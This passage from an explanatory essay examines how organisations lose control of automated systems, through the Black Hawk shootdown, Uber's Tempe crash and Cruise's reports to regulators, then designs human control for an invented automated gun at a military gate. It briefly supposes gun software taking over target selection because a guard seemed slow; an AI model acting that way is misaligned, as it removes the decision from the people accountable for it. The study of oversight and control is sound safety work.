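The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so their work cannot show how many others did the same things and still had accidents. Navies can also pay for spare people and constant practice more easily than a company with competitors can. Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had detonated by accident, which seemed to support the Berkeley group's theory, but Sagan found a series of alarming near misses and thought they fitted Perrow's theory better. A defender of high reliability theory can answer that the safeguards worked each time. Because both sides can cite near misses as evidence,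 it is hard to settle the dispute by counting them.

### Pressure towards the limit

Neither theory quite explains why a safe organisation becomes less safe. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation in 1997. He pictured daily work as moving within three limits. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from the financial limit by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the workload limit by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures move work towards the accident limit. Safety campaigns push back, but they usually don't last as long as these pressures.

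People get clear signals about money and effort every day, but may get none about the limit beyond which accidents happen until they cross it. Layers of protection make this worse. If a mechanic skips a check and an inspector catches the fault, no accident follows, and the mechanic learns that skipping the check saves ten minutes. Meanwhile, the inspector may have started to rely on the mechanic. Neither knows what the other has stopped doing, so neither can tell how much they can safely leave out.

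Rasmussen's example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the berth, the timetable and the crew's duties, each for local reasons.

His account is qualitative, and nobody can plot the accident limit in advance. After an accident, almost any earlier shortcut looks like a step towards it, although people take shortcuts every day without harm and sometimes for good reasons.

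### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an AWACS radar aircraft was there to control the traffic. Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, examined the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and found no single failure large enough to explain it.

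The operation's rules required fighters to search the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered. Army helicopters had long been entering before the fighters, because their missions required it and nothing bad had happened. Aircraft were supposed to switch to a different identification code when they entered Iraq, but the helicopter crews did not know this and kept using the code for Turkey. They also stayed on the radio frequency for flights to the zone, while the fighters used the frequency for the zone itself. The AWACS controllers had let this become routine, and it was unclear which of them was responsible for helicopters inside Iraq.

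That morning, the fighter pilots believed they were the first to arrive. They detected two slow aircraft, sent an identification query and got no reply on the code they expected. They flew past to look at them and mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, a Soviet-made helicopter that Iraq used. The AWACS crew had spoken to the Black Hawks earlier but did not warn the fighters.

Snook called this process *practical drift*, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Planners write strict rules because they expect the units to depend closely on each other. For months the units hardly meet, so the rules seem to waste time, and each unit adapts them to its own work. When something brings the units together again, each follows its own adapted practice but assumes that the others still follow the original rules. This assumption causes much of the harm. The fighter pilots would have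 been safer if they had known that Army helicopters ignored the order of entry.

This drift is therefore hard to detect from inside any one unit. The helicopter crews' way of working suited helicopters, and nearly three years of flights without incident supported it. However, Snook reconstructed the process after the deaths, and he had no comparable operation that had drifted as far without an accident. His account is better at explaining how the shootdown could happen than at showing how often drift leads to accidents.

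### What autonomous components add

HFM-322, a NATO research workshop on meaningful human control, made failures of this kind its fifth theme. Its reviewer found few serious studies of them and advised postponing the subject. That may be sensible for a research programme, but armies are still buying the machines. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the later NATO group HFM-330 insisted that control is part of a complex socio-technical system and not a simple attribute. Because there are so few serious studies, much of what follows is reasoning from a few cases.

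Autonomous components make it easier for an organisation to lose track of how uncertain its information is. Suppose a drone's software reports a possible missile launcher with 70 per cent confidence. An analyst enters "launcher" in a shared database that has no field for confidence, and a planner in another headquarters reads the entry as confirmed. A second program then finds both the entry and a briefing that repeats it, and counts them as two sources. If the odds were even to begin with, two independent reports that are each 70 per cent reliable would justify about 84 per cent confidence, but there was only one report, so confidence should still be 70 per cent. People also fail to pass on their doubts, but a planner who telephones a human observer may notice that the observer is unsure.

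Errors can also spread faster, because a fault in a fleet's software is present in every car at once, whereas a careless driver endangers the people near one car. Repairs spread just as quickly if somebody recognises the fault.

Machines may also sort the world into different categories from those their supervisors use. A supervisor who sees a person crossing the road will tend to assume that the software has recognised them too, and will wait for the car to brake.

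Finally, separately built systems can interact in ways that nobody planned. In 2003, interference between Patriot radars created a false missile track, though each radar might have worked well alone. A team that tests only its own system will miss such problems. In Perrow's terms, autonomous components can make an organisation both more complex and more tightly coupled, while the people who used to provide slack have moved to other work.

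### The Uber test car in Tempe

All of these problems except the rapid spread of errors appeared in a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. One employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account and reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

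| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
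| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |

The sensors had detected her in good time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The changing labels were a sign that the system had not reliably identified what it was tracking. The component that predicted her movement used only the latest label, so this uncertainty was lost within one machine, much as it can be lost when information passes between two headquarters.

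The software also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, even though Uber's trainers used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach the supervising drivers to look out for them. Drivers said that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Uber's engineers delayed braking deliberately because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the system waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. It did not alert the driver when this second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the system did not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

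The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them. Switching off the factory system avoided an unplanned interaction but removed a layer of protection. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movement and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre that re-enacted the crash with a dummy also found that a standard Volvo stopped in time or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system had priority, so both could run together.

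Uber had also reduced the staff in its test cars. Until the autumn of 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. This removed a colleague who might have noticed a hazard or seen the driver using a phone, and the remaining driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to record events. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people.

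The driver was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

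Uber had reason to know that drivers used their phones while driving, because it caught 18 of them breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed hers. Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety management.

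The driver chose to watch the video, but the company had decided on the missing category of pedestrian, the delayed braking, the disabled factory system, the single driver and the rare checks. Most of these decisions had a technical or commercial reason, and all of them left the remaining risk with the driver. Nobody was responsible for assessing their combined effect. An engineer could accept the braking delay because a driver was watching, while a manager could halve the crew because the new tablet made the job easier.

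The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's impaired condition and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. Explaining how the company lost control is different from assigning blame, and depends more on how these causes relied on each other than on their order in the list. A more attentive driver would probably have prevented this death, but Uber would still have been relying on every driver to stay alert on every trip.

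The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe fits Rasmussen's account better than Snook's. Uber cut the crew in each car so that it could run more cars, which moved work closer to the limit of safe operation. But the braking delay was part of the design, and Uber had no safety plan from which its practice could drift.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Regulators have their own control loop over companies that operate autonomous cars. They observe what the cars do, mostly through the companies' reports, and they can suspend a permit. If a report omits an important fact about an incident, regulators lose the ability to observe what happened and may have no reason to act.

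On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but also hit her. The taxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact. According to Cruise, the taxi therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. Every car in the fleet had the same fault, and Cruise later recalled all 950 of its driving systems.

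Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told the authorities. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company's briefings the next day. Notes from one preparatory meeting called it "the biggest issue". Even so, nobody mentioned the dragging to the federal road-safety agency (NHTSA) or California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The staff planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself", and then answer questions. Internet problems probably kept the officials from seeing the end, and in the federal meeting the presenter paused the video at the first impact and never resumed it. The officials did not ask about the dragging. City officials who saw the whole video uninterrupted that afternoon asked about it.

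Cruise's written reports to NHTSA show how information can get lost between colleagues. NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and more senior staff revised it without adding it. A week later, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, especially about the pedestrian. One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this to cover both questions and reported that there were no updates, apparently without a lawyer reviewing the text. Cruise mentioned the dragging only in its third report, a month after the crash, when its owner, General Motors, pressed for it. NHTSA had received the full video within hours of the first briefing, so the omission did not hide the dragging from it for long.

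Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting news reports that the taxi had caused the accident. It found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, though some employees had heard that a colleague was relieved when state officials failed to notice the dragging. The firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) also observed that the firm's report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

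The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (Claims Journal, 2024). Misunderstandings therefore do not fully explain the case. The paralegal's mistake explains the wording of one report, but not why better-informed people left the record uncorrected for weeks.

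### Signs an outsider could look for

Inspectors, insurers and journalists can look for safeguards that exist on paper but no longer have any effect, though they cannot measure how close an organisation is to an accident.

One possible sign of a gradual loss of control is that people almost never override the machine. As with the approval of targets, the override rate is informative only if someone knows how often the machine is wrong. Suppose an audit finds that 5 per cent of a system's recommendations are mistaken. If reviewers reject only two in every 1,000 recommendations, they let through at least 48 of the roughly 50 mistaken ones.

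Disabled alarms and automatic protections are easier to check, because the equipment's settings usually record them. There may be a good reason to switch one off, since frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore warnings. An outsider can ask who approved the change, what replaced the lost protection and when somebody will review the decision. Uber relied largely on the driver to replace the Volvo's emergency braking.

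Staff cuts after a quiet period deserve suspicion because a quiet period is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a route produced one potentially fatal situation in every 100,000 trips, a fleet would have about a 61 per cent chance of completing 50,000 trips without meeting one. It is more useful to judge the cuts by the evidence that the remaining staff could do the whole job, including on a bad day.

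Skipped drills and checks may be the clearest sign that an organisation is losing control, since organisations usually drop them when they are busy and feel safe. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said staff had abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive". A drill might have revealed this problem earlier. Uber's rules required drug tests on hiring, at random and after a crash, but it never tested the driver in Tempe, even after the crash there. Outsiders should ask for records of all checks, including those that found nothing. Uber had recorded only violations, so it could not show investigators how often its supervisors had checked.

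## How can a system be designed so that people keep control?

Uber's engineers and managers made their decisions separately and left the driver to deal with the remaining risk. Designers who want people to keep control have to work out early what those people will need, while the machine, the site and the jobs can still change. This applies the Tavistock researchers' principle of joint design to control.

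An example from the Dutch research institute TNO shows what this involves. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues describe an imaginary military base in a city. For months, attackers have driven cars full of explosives at its gate. The cars look like ordinary traffic until they accelerate close to the entrance, so the guards have very little time to react even when they recognise an attack. The commander has installed RivalReveal, a set of rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle. A guard can give the guns orders in advance, and they then fire automatically inside a set target zone. The site is cramped, so the base's own staff sometimes have to be in that zone. The guns might hit bystanders, and the guard might mistake an innocent driver for an attacker or the reverse.

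### Deciding who does what

Function allocation is the division of a system's tasks between people and machines. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts compared what each does better. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), this approach later became known as the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

For the guns, such a list would give watching, tracking and aiming to the machine, and judging a driver's intentions to the guard. But handing over the watching makes the guard worse at judging. A guard who watches the road all morning learns that a baker's van comes at seven and that taxis speed up after the bend. Once the software does the watching, the guard looks up only when an alert sounds, and has to judge the driver without this knowledge.

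Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that lists of what people do better and what machines do better wrongly assume a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In their view, automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how people and machines can get along together. Jamieson and Skraaning similarly welcome models of automation that include teamwork and trust, because models based only on how people process information may not describe operators in complex systems.

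A designer can still use a list to rule out bad choices, such as asking a guard to aim by hand at a speeding car. But the designer must also consider what each person will no longer see, practise or know. At the gate, the guard could keep watching the road alongside the software, although this saves no labour.

Team design patterns are a newer way to compare arrangements for sharing work. Each pattern describes one arrangement, when to use it, and its advantages and disadvantages. Van Diggelen (2019), in *Meaningful Human Control*, gives the example of teleoperation, in which a person operates a machine from a distance. Teleoperation suits machines that can do little by themselves, if skilled operators are available. It provides a clear single point of control but gives the operator a heavy workload.

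*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023) describes a mixed control pattern, in which the machine does the work that raises no moral question and a person takes over when they notice one. For instance, the gun software could track every car, and the guard could take over when one behaved oddly. The pattern's weak point is that the guard has to notice in time that there is a decision to make. Van Diggelen suggests that software could recognise morally sensitive situations and leave the decisions to people. The guard would then depend on the software's alerts, and people using automated aids often miss events that the aids do not flag.

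### Finding the hazards

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out in advance how a system could do harm. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part is broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold, and whose computer receives a false signal that the craft has touched down. The computer disables the thruster while the craft is still in the air, and the craft crashes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise notes that a system containing AI can cause a loss while every component in the control loop works properly.

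The analyst begins by naming the losses to prevent. At the gate, these are the death or injury of innocent people and the destruction of the base by a bomb. Next come the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses:

- The guns fire at, or close to, someone who is not attacking.
- An attacking car gets past the guns.

Reversing the hazards gives the constraints that the guns must not fire near innocent people and that no attacking car may get past them. Constraints like these can be too general to build from. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, includes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities. That is a reasonable aim, but an engineer still needs to know which safeguard to use and how much of it.

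The analyst then draws the control structure, showing who controls what and which information each controller gets back. The commander sets the target zone, the hours and the rules, and receives incident reports. The guard, who sees camera pictures and the guns' status, arms the guns, orders them to fire and can stop them. The software aims and fires the guns, using data from its sensors.

Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a command can be dangerous. Applied to the guard's order to fire, they are:

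- The guard does not give the order when an attacker comes.
- The guard gives it when the driver is innocent.
- The guard gives it too late to stop the car, or too early, before people have left the zone.
- The firing stops before the car does, or continues afterwards.

According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a full description of an unsafe control action has five parts: who acts, the type of mistake, the command involved, the circumstances, and the resulting hazard. The analyst then looks for causes. The table shows this for three cases, with invented details.

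| Unsafe control action | How it could happen | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| The guard orders the guns to fire at a car that has sped up for an innocent reason, so they hit its passengers. | Ordinary drivers also accelerate after the bus stop. The guard knows that attackers accelerate, and the screen shows the car's speed but not what is normal there. | Move the bus stop and build speed humps, so that few innocent drivers accelerate near the gate. |
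| The guard does not cancel a standing order to fire when base staff enter the target zone, so the guns may hit them. | The last shift left the guns in automatic mode. The new guard thinks every burst still needs approval, because the mode appears on another screen. | End standing orders at every change of shift. Lock the guns whenever the staff door to the zone is open. |
| The software keeps the guns firing after the car has stopped, so they hit people running from it. | Dust hides the car, and the software goes on aiming at the position it predicted. | Allow one short burst per order. Hold fire when the software loses sight of the car. |

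All of these cases can occur without a broken component. The analyst also has to repeat the work after each change, because fixing one problem can create another. If the guns hold fire whenever they lose sight of a car, an attacker can use smoke to get through. Locking the guns while the door is open protects the staff but leaves the gate undefended.

There is some evidence that STPA finds problems that other methods miss. Kim's slides on using STPA for subsea equipment summarise a 2006 report on the American missile defence system, which had already been through standard hazard analyses. Two people using STPA for three months found so many flaws that deployment was delayed for six months while engineers fixed them. In a Japanese trial on an unmanned spacecraft, STPA found everything in an existing fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to combinations of failures, and some further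 hazards. According to a document from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, STPA can be more effective than the industry's traditional methods for hazards with systemic causes.

The missile defence case does not show how many flaws two people would have found in another three months with the older methods. Finding more hazards also helps only if someone removes them, and the analysis does not show how likely each hazard is.

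### The time budget

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* suggests that badly timed commands may be especially hard to prevent when people and AI work at different speeds. A designer should therefore compare the time a person needs with the time the situation allows.

Suppose a car comes into the cameras' view 400 metres before the line by which the guns must stop it. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it will reach the line in about 27 seconds. The guard and the guns together need 24 seconds: four to detect the car, eight to understand what it is doing, six to decide, and six to give the order and stop it. The guard can decide in time, with less than three seconds to spare. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car arrives in 20 seconds and the guard is four seconds short. These figures are invented, but a base could measure its own in rehearsals.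 It should plan for slow responses as well as average ones, because a response that usually takes 24 seconds will sometimes take 30.

Even the slower car may leave too little time, because the attackers drive normally at first. If the driver accelerates from 15 to 25 metres per second with 200 metres left, the car arrives in eight seconds. The guard has already detected the car, but the remaining steps take 20 seconds. The useful measure is therefore the time left after the first sign of an attack.

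*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) divides control measures into three groups. People can limit how the weapon works, for example by restricting its targets, area and duration. They can control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians away. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene. At 20 metres per second, the guard at the gate has no time to intervene, so the base has to rely on limiting the weapon and controlling the surroundings.

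Suppose engineers place concrete blocks that force every car to weave through the last 200 metres at 8 metres per second. That stretch now takes 25 seconds, so a car that arrives at 20 metres per second needs 35 seconds in all, and the guard again has time to decide. Ramming the blocks is also a much clearer sign of an attack than speeding up. The commander could authorise the guns in advance to fire at any vehicle that breaks through, as long as nobody is in the target zone.

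Heijnen and colleagues sort control methods by how long they take to have an effect. Shaping infrastructure, such as by putting up a fence, takes more than a day. The blocks at the gate are one such measure. They give the guard more control than a faster computer would, but they also delay ambulances and supplies, and a queue of cars outside a base is itself a target.

### Writing the requirements

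Engineers cannot design for "enough time" or "sufficient understanding" until someone specifies how much is enough. The NATO group HFM-330 therefore drafted model requirements from the six dimensions of control, with blanks for each project to fill in with something measurable. Boardman and McNeish reproduce these requirements. All the requirements assume appropriately trained people, so training is part of the specification. The following table fills in the blanks for the guns with invented figures.

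| Dimension | Requirement for the guns |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The guard can order the guns to fire, sound a warning, close the barrier or hold fire, each with a single action. |
| Power to affect behaviour | The guard can stop all the guns within one second in any mode. The commander can limit their zone, hours and types of target. |
| Time | At least 30 seconds pass between the alert and the car's arrival at the stopping line, unless the guns are working under prior orders. |
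| Understanding of the situation | The guard can see the whole zone and notices a person in it in at least 19 of 20 trials. Before giving prior orders, the guard also sees which staff and deliveries are due in the period they cover. |
| Understanding of the system | The main screen always shows the mode, which guns are armed and any sensor fault. |
| Ability to predict | After training, the guard correctly predicts in at least 18 of 20 exercises whether the guns will fire. |

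Each requirement needs an acceptance test with real guards. Designers can also use the figures to find out on paper that a design is impossible, which is much cheaper than finding out after buying the guns. Without the concrete blocks, for instance, the site could not provide 30 seconds even for the car travelling at 15 metres per second.

Even with precise figures, someone must still decide what is acceptable. A guard who notices a person in 19 of 20 trials still misses one, and an engineer should not decide alone whether the base can accept that. Heijnen and colleagues worry about this because developers given a vague specification end up making moral choices nobody asked them to make. Boardman and McNeish offer the requirements as examples and think good methods still need significant further work. It is not yet known whether systems built to such requirements keep people in control better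 than others.

### Choosing the form of control

The same guns can work under several forms of control. Calvert (2025) describes three in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed for weapons: denied, boxed and supervised autonomy. Heijnen and colleagues add two more. Adaptive automation adjusts the machine's autonomy to the situation and the operator's workload, and "plays" are prepared plans that a person can call up.

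| Form | At the gate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Denied autonomy | The guard orders every burst. | Attackers get through when the guard is too slow. |
| Boxed autonomy | The guns fire by themselves, but only within limits that the commander has set. | Nobody judges the particular car, which might be an ambulance with failed brakes. |
| Supervised autonomy | The guns choose targets and fire unless the guard stops them. | The guard has to stay alert for hours and then veto a mistake within seconds. |
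| Adjustable autonomy | The guard orders each burst until several cars come at once, when the guns switch to automatic. | The guard may not know which mode is active, or may suddenly have to take over. |
| Agreement in advance | The guard calls "close the gate". Barriers drop, staff leave the zone, and for ten minutes the guns may fire at any car that breaks through. | Everyone has to rehearse the plan, and it may not fit an attack that nobody foresaw. |

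A base can use different forms of control on different occasions. Amoroso and Tamburrini later suggested "if–then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon will work determine the form of control. Here, one rule might be that if anyone is in the zone, the guard must order every burst. Another might be that if the zone is empty and a car rams the blocks, the guns may fire by themselves. The difficulty is knowing whether a rule's condition is met. If a camera fails, the software may report that the zone is empty when it is full of people, so the rules also have to cover the case in which nobody can tell. Requiring the guard's approval in that case would be safer for bystanders, but it would give the attacker an advantage.

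Adjustable autonomy is attractive because it gives people as much of the work as they can handle at the time. But it changes the guard's job when the guard is busiest. In *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), Schraagen warns that sudden transfers of control are known to surprise people. A prepared play avoids some of this trouble because the guard starts it and has practised what follows. For guns, letting the guard change the mode therefore seems wiser than letting software change it after estimating the guard's workload.

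Schraagen also reports a more radical proposal from Missy Cummings. For moving targets that appear suddenly, she would replace last-second human control with certification, meaning rigorous tests that show the weapon does better than people would in similar circumstances. This addresses the lack of time, since pressing a button after two seconds of thought offers little protection. But Schraagen argues that systems tested in peacetime may not be robust enough for war, and an enemy will look for situations that the tests left out.

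The simplest option is to ban the weapon in certain places. Van Diggelen points out that inspectors cannot check a weapon for meaningful human control the way they can check a shell for an illegal chemical, because control also depends on the people and the setting. He therefore suggests banning some uses by context, for example allowing armed land robots on open battlefields but not in cities. A similar rule for guns would forbid RivalReveal, since the base is in a city. Bystanders would be safe from the guns, but the base would have to rely on barriers, a closed road or greater distance from traffic. If none of these were possible, more people might die in bomb attacks.

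### A chatty co-pilot

Even with enough time, the guard needs to know what the software is doing. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blamed many accidents on poor feedback from automation rather than on automation itself. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power from one engine. The autopilot compensated until it no longer could, and by then the crew did not have time to find the cause. The plane dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

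Norman imagines a captain who hands the controls to a first officer instead of an autopilot. A first officer who had to keep correcting the plane's course would probably mention it, and everyone would look for the reason. In a real case, a second officer remarked on an odd fuel reading without knowing what it meant. The captain then noticed that the control wheel was turned to one side. The autopilot had been compensating for a fuel leak without alerting the crew. The pilots could see the wheel all along, but nobody had pointed it out.

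Human partners can also be silent. Norman describes a 1979 crash in which a first officer called out that the plane was too low and got no answer. The captain may already have been dead, but he rarely answered anyway, so his silence seemed normal. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to become incapacitated during the approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

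For the guns, a chatty design would report changes before they become emergencies. It might report that it has twice lost sight of a van behind a bus, or that it keeps having to correct the left gun's aim, but it should not report every car. Norman warned against systems in which each instrument sounds its own alarm, and admitted that designers did not yet know how to give feedback in a natural way. His cases show why silence is dangerous, but not how much feedback helps. In an article on aviation, Barshi cites Dekker and Woods's more recent description of some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong". Designers cannot rule out that a machine will be wrong, so they should at least make it give its operators feedback.

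Showing uncertainty is part of this. The guard's screen could show that the software has identified a van but cannot detect whether anyone is behind the wall, instead of showing only a label and score like the sergeant's. The case for such displays at a gate relies on reasoning from accidents like the one in Tempe, not on trials with guards. The displays also take time to read. If reading the extra information takes three seconds, that uses up the whole margin for a car travelling at 15 metres per second. The software should therefore give most of it before an alert, while the guard is watching ordinary traffic.

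### Teammate or tool?

Designers disagree about whether to treat autonomous software as a teammate or a tool. Van Diggelen favours the teammate approach because people who only supervise a machine have the dull job of acting as its failsafe. A machine designed as a teammate could take an active part in the collaboration and help to redistribute tasks as the situation changes. Norman's diagnosis is compatible with both approaches. He thought that automation had become intelligent enough to take over people's work but not to keep them informed, and that designers should make it either more intelligent or less.

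The objection to calling AI a "teammate" is that people may expect too much of it. Human colleagues can explain themselves, notice when someone is struggling and answer for what they did. A guard who thinks of the gun software as a colleague may expect all this from it, and may feel less responsible for its mistakes. Herrmann accepts that AI may be a tool in one setting and a team member in another, but wants people to be able to negotiate its role. He also thinks it must be completely clear whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, because otherwise nobody can establish who is accountable.

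A tool can be required to do much of what makes a teammate useful, such as reporting changes, warning that a sensor is failing and showing what it will do next. Whether the software is designed as a tool or a teammate matters more when it may redistribute the work. A good human teammate takes over when a colleague is overloaded, and gun software designed on that model might start choosing targets because the guard seemed slow. The guns should therefore remain a tool in the decision to fire, which the guard should make.

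### Training, staffing and the authority to refuse

The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had practised responding quickly but not recognising false alarms. Guards at the gate should therefore train on a mix of real attacks, ordinary traffic and failures that engineers already know about, and learn afterwards which decisions were right.

There is some evidence that training helps. Students in Skitka's experiment followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation bias, and the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier work had performed. Neither experiment involved guards or weapons. Training also cannot give a guard missing information, such as what is inside a van.

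The base has to staff the gate for its busiest minute. If two suspicious cars approach together, a guard who deals with them in turn needs 48 seconds and has only 27. A second guard would solve this, but a second crew member made little difference in Skitka's experiment. The two guards should therefore have separate jobs, such as one lane each, with a rule about who helps when both cars are in one lane. The base also needs enough guards to rotate them, because their attention fades when they watch a quiet display. Most of them will have little to do on most days, so they will be an obvious target for budget cuts.

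Guards also need the authority to refuse. Herrmann argues that people should be able to decide when in a task to use AI, veto its results, and interrupt part of a process without stopping all of it. At the gate, a guard who distrusts the guns could switch off automatic fire and keep the cameras tracking. This authority is of little use if the guard expects to be punished for using it. The commander cannot promise that holding fire will have no consequences, because people may die, but can promise to judge the decision by what the guard could see at the time. If the base requires a written explanation for holding fire, it should also require one for firing, so that neither choice involves less paperwork. On aircraft carriers, even junior sailors can stop a landing, but this is only weak evidence that such authority works, because carrier crews take so many other precautions.

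### Feedback after use

Designers will make some mistakes, and attackers will adapt to the measures that work. Heijnen and colleagues therefore propose a socio-technical feedback loop (SOTEF) with four connected loops. Governance sets laws and principles, design turns them into requirements, development builds the system and trains its users, and operation uses it. Each loop directs the faster ones inside it and is adjusted based on their results. For RivalReveal, a legal review of the weapon would lead to requirements for the guard's screen and for what the guns do when something fails. Later incidents could change the training, the design or even the ethical guidelines.

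Suppose the guards hold fire after 40 alerts in the first month, and 31 of these turn out to be delivery vans accelerating away from the bus stop. This could lead to a change in each loop:

- **Operation:** the commander tells every shift about the vans and switches off automatic fire during delivery hours.
- **Development:** engineers retrain the software with pictures of the vans.
- **Design:** planners move the bus stop.
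- **Governance:** the army requires a traffic survey before any other base installs the guns.

The base needs both to switch off automatic fire, which takes minutes, and to get army policy changed, which may take a year. If guards merely learn to ignore vans, attackers could start using them. The base also needs to record alerts that came to nothing, which busy guards have little reason to write down.

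Heijnen and colleagues argue that debates about control often overlook the period between development and use, when someone has to adapt a finished system to a particular place, and that methods for doing this are lacking. For example, a gun that passed its tests on a straight desert road still needs new limits for a city street with a bus stop. Boardman and McNeish add that reviews matter most just after a system enters service, after engineers retrain it, and when it moves to a new setting. They also want staff to have a way to report a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

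The SOTEF loop is not yet proven in practice. Heijnen and colleagues were still testing it on realistic cases when they described it, and they do not claim that any combination of methods guarantees good behaviour. The loop also depends on lawyers, engineers, soldiers and perhaps local residents having the time, money and willingness to take part, and Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge that such openness is rare. A commander could start smaller by appointing one person to read every report from the gate, with the power to switch off automatic fire until someone has dealt with any problem reported.

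## How can anyone tell whether control is present?

Suppose an army inspector wants to find out whether the sergeant in the invented drone case has any control over the strikes. She is at her post and says she is confident in her decisions, and the log shows that she looked at every picture and let several proposals lapse. She could still be choosing no better than a coin toss, since she may have let the wrong proposals lapse. Her confidence is poor evidence too, because the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues usually felt sure of the defective code they accepted, and had nearly always checked it.

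To learn more, the inspector has to compare what the operator believes or does with facts the inspector already knows, such as what was in the trucks or which proposals were wrong.

### Testing what people know

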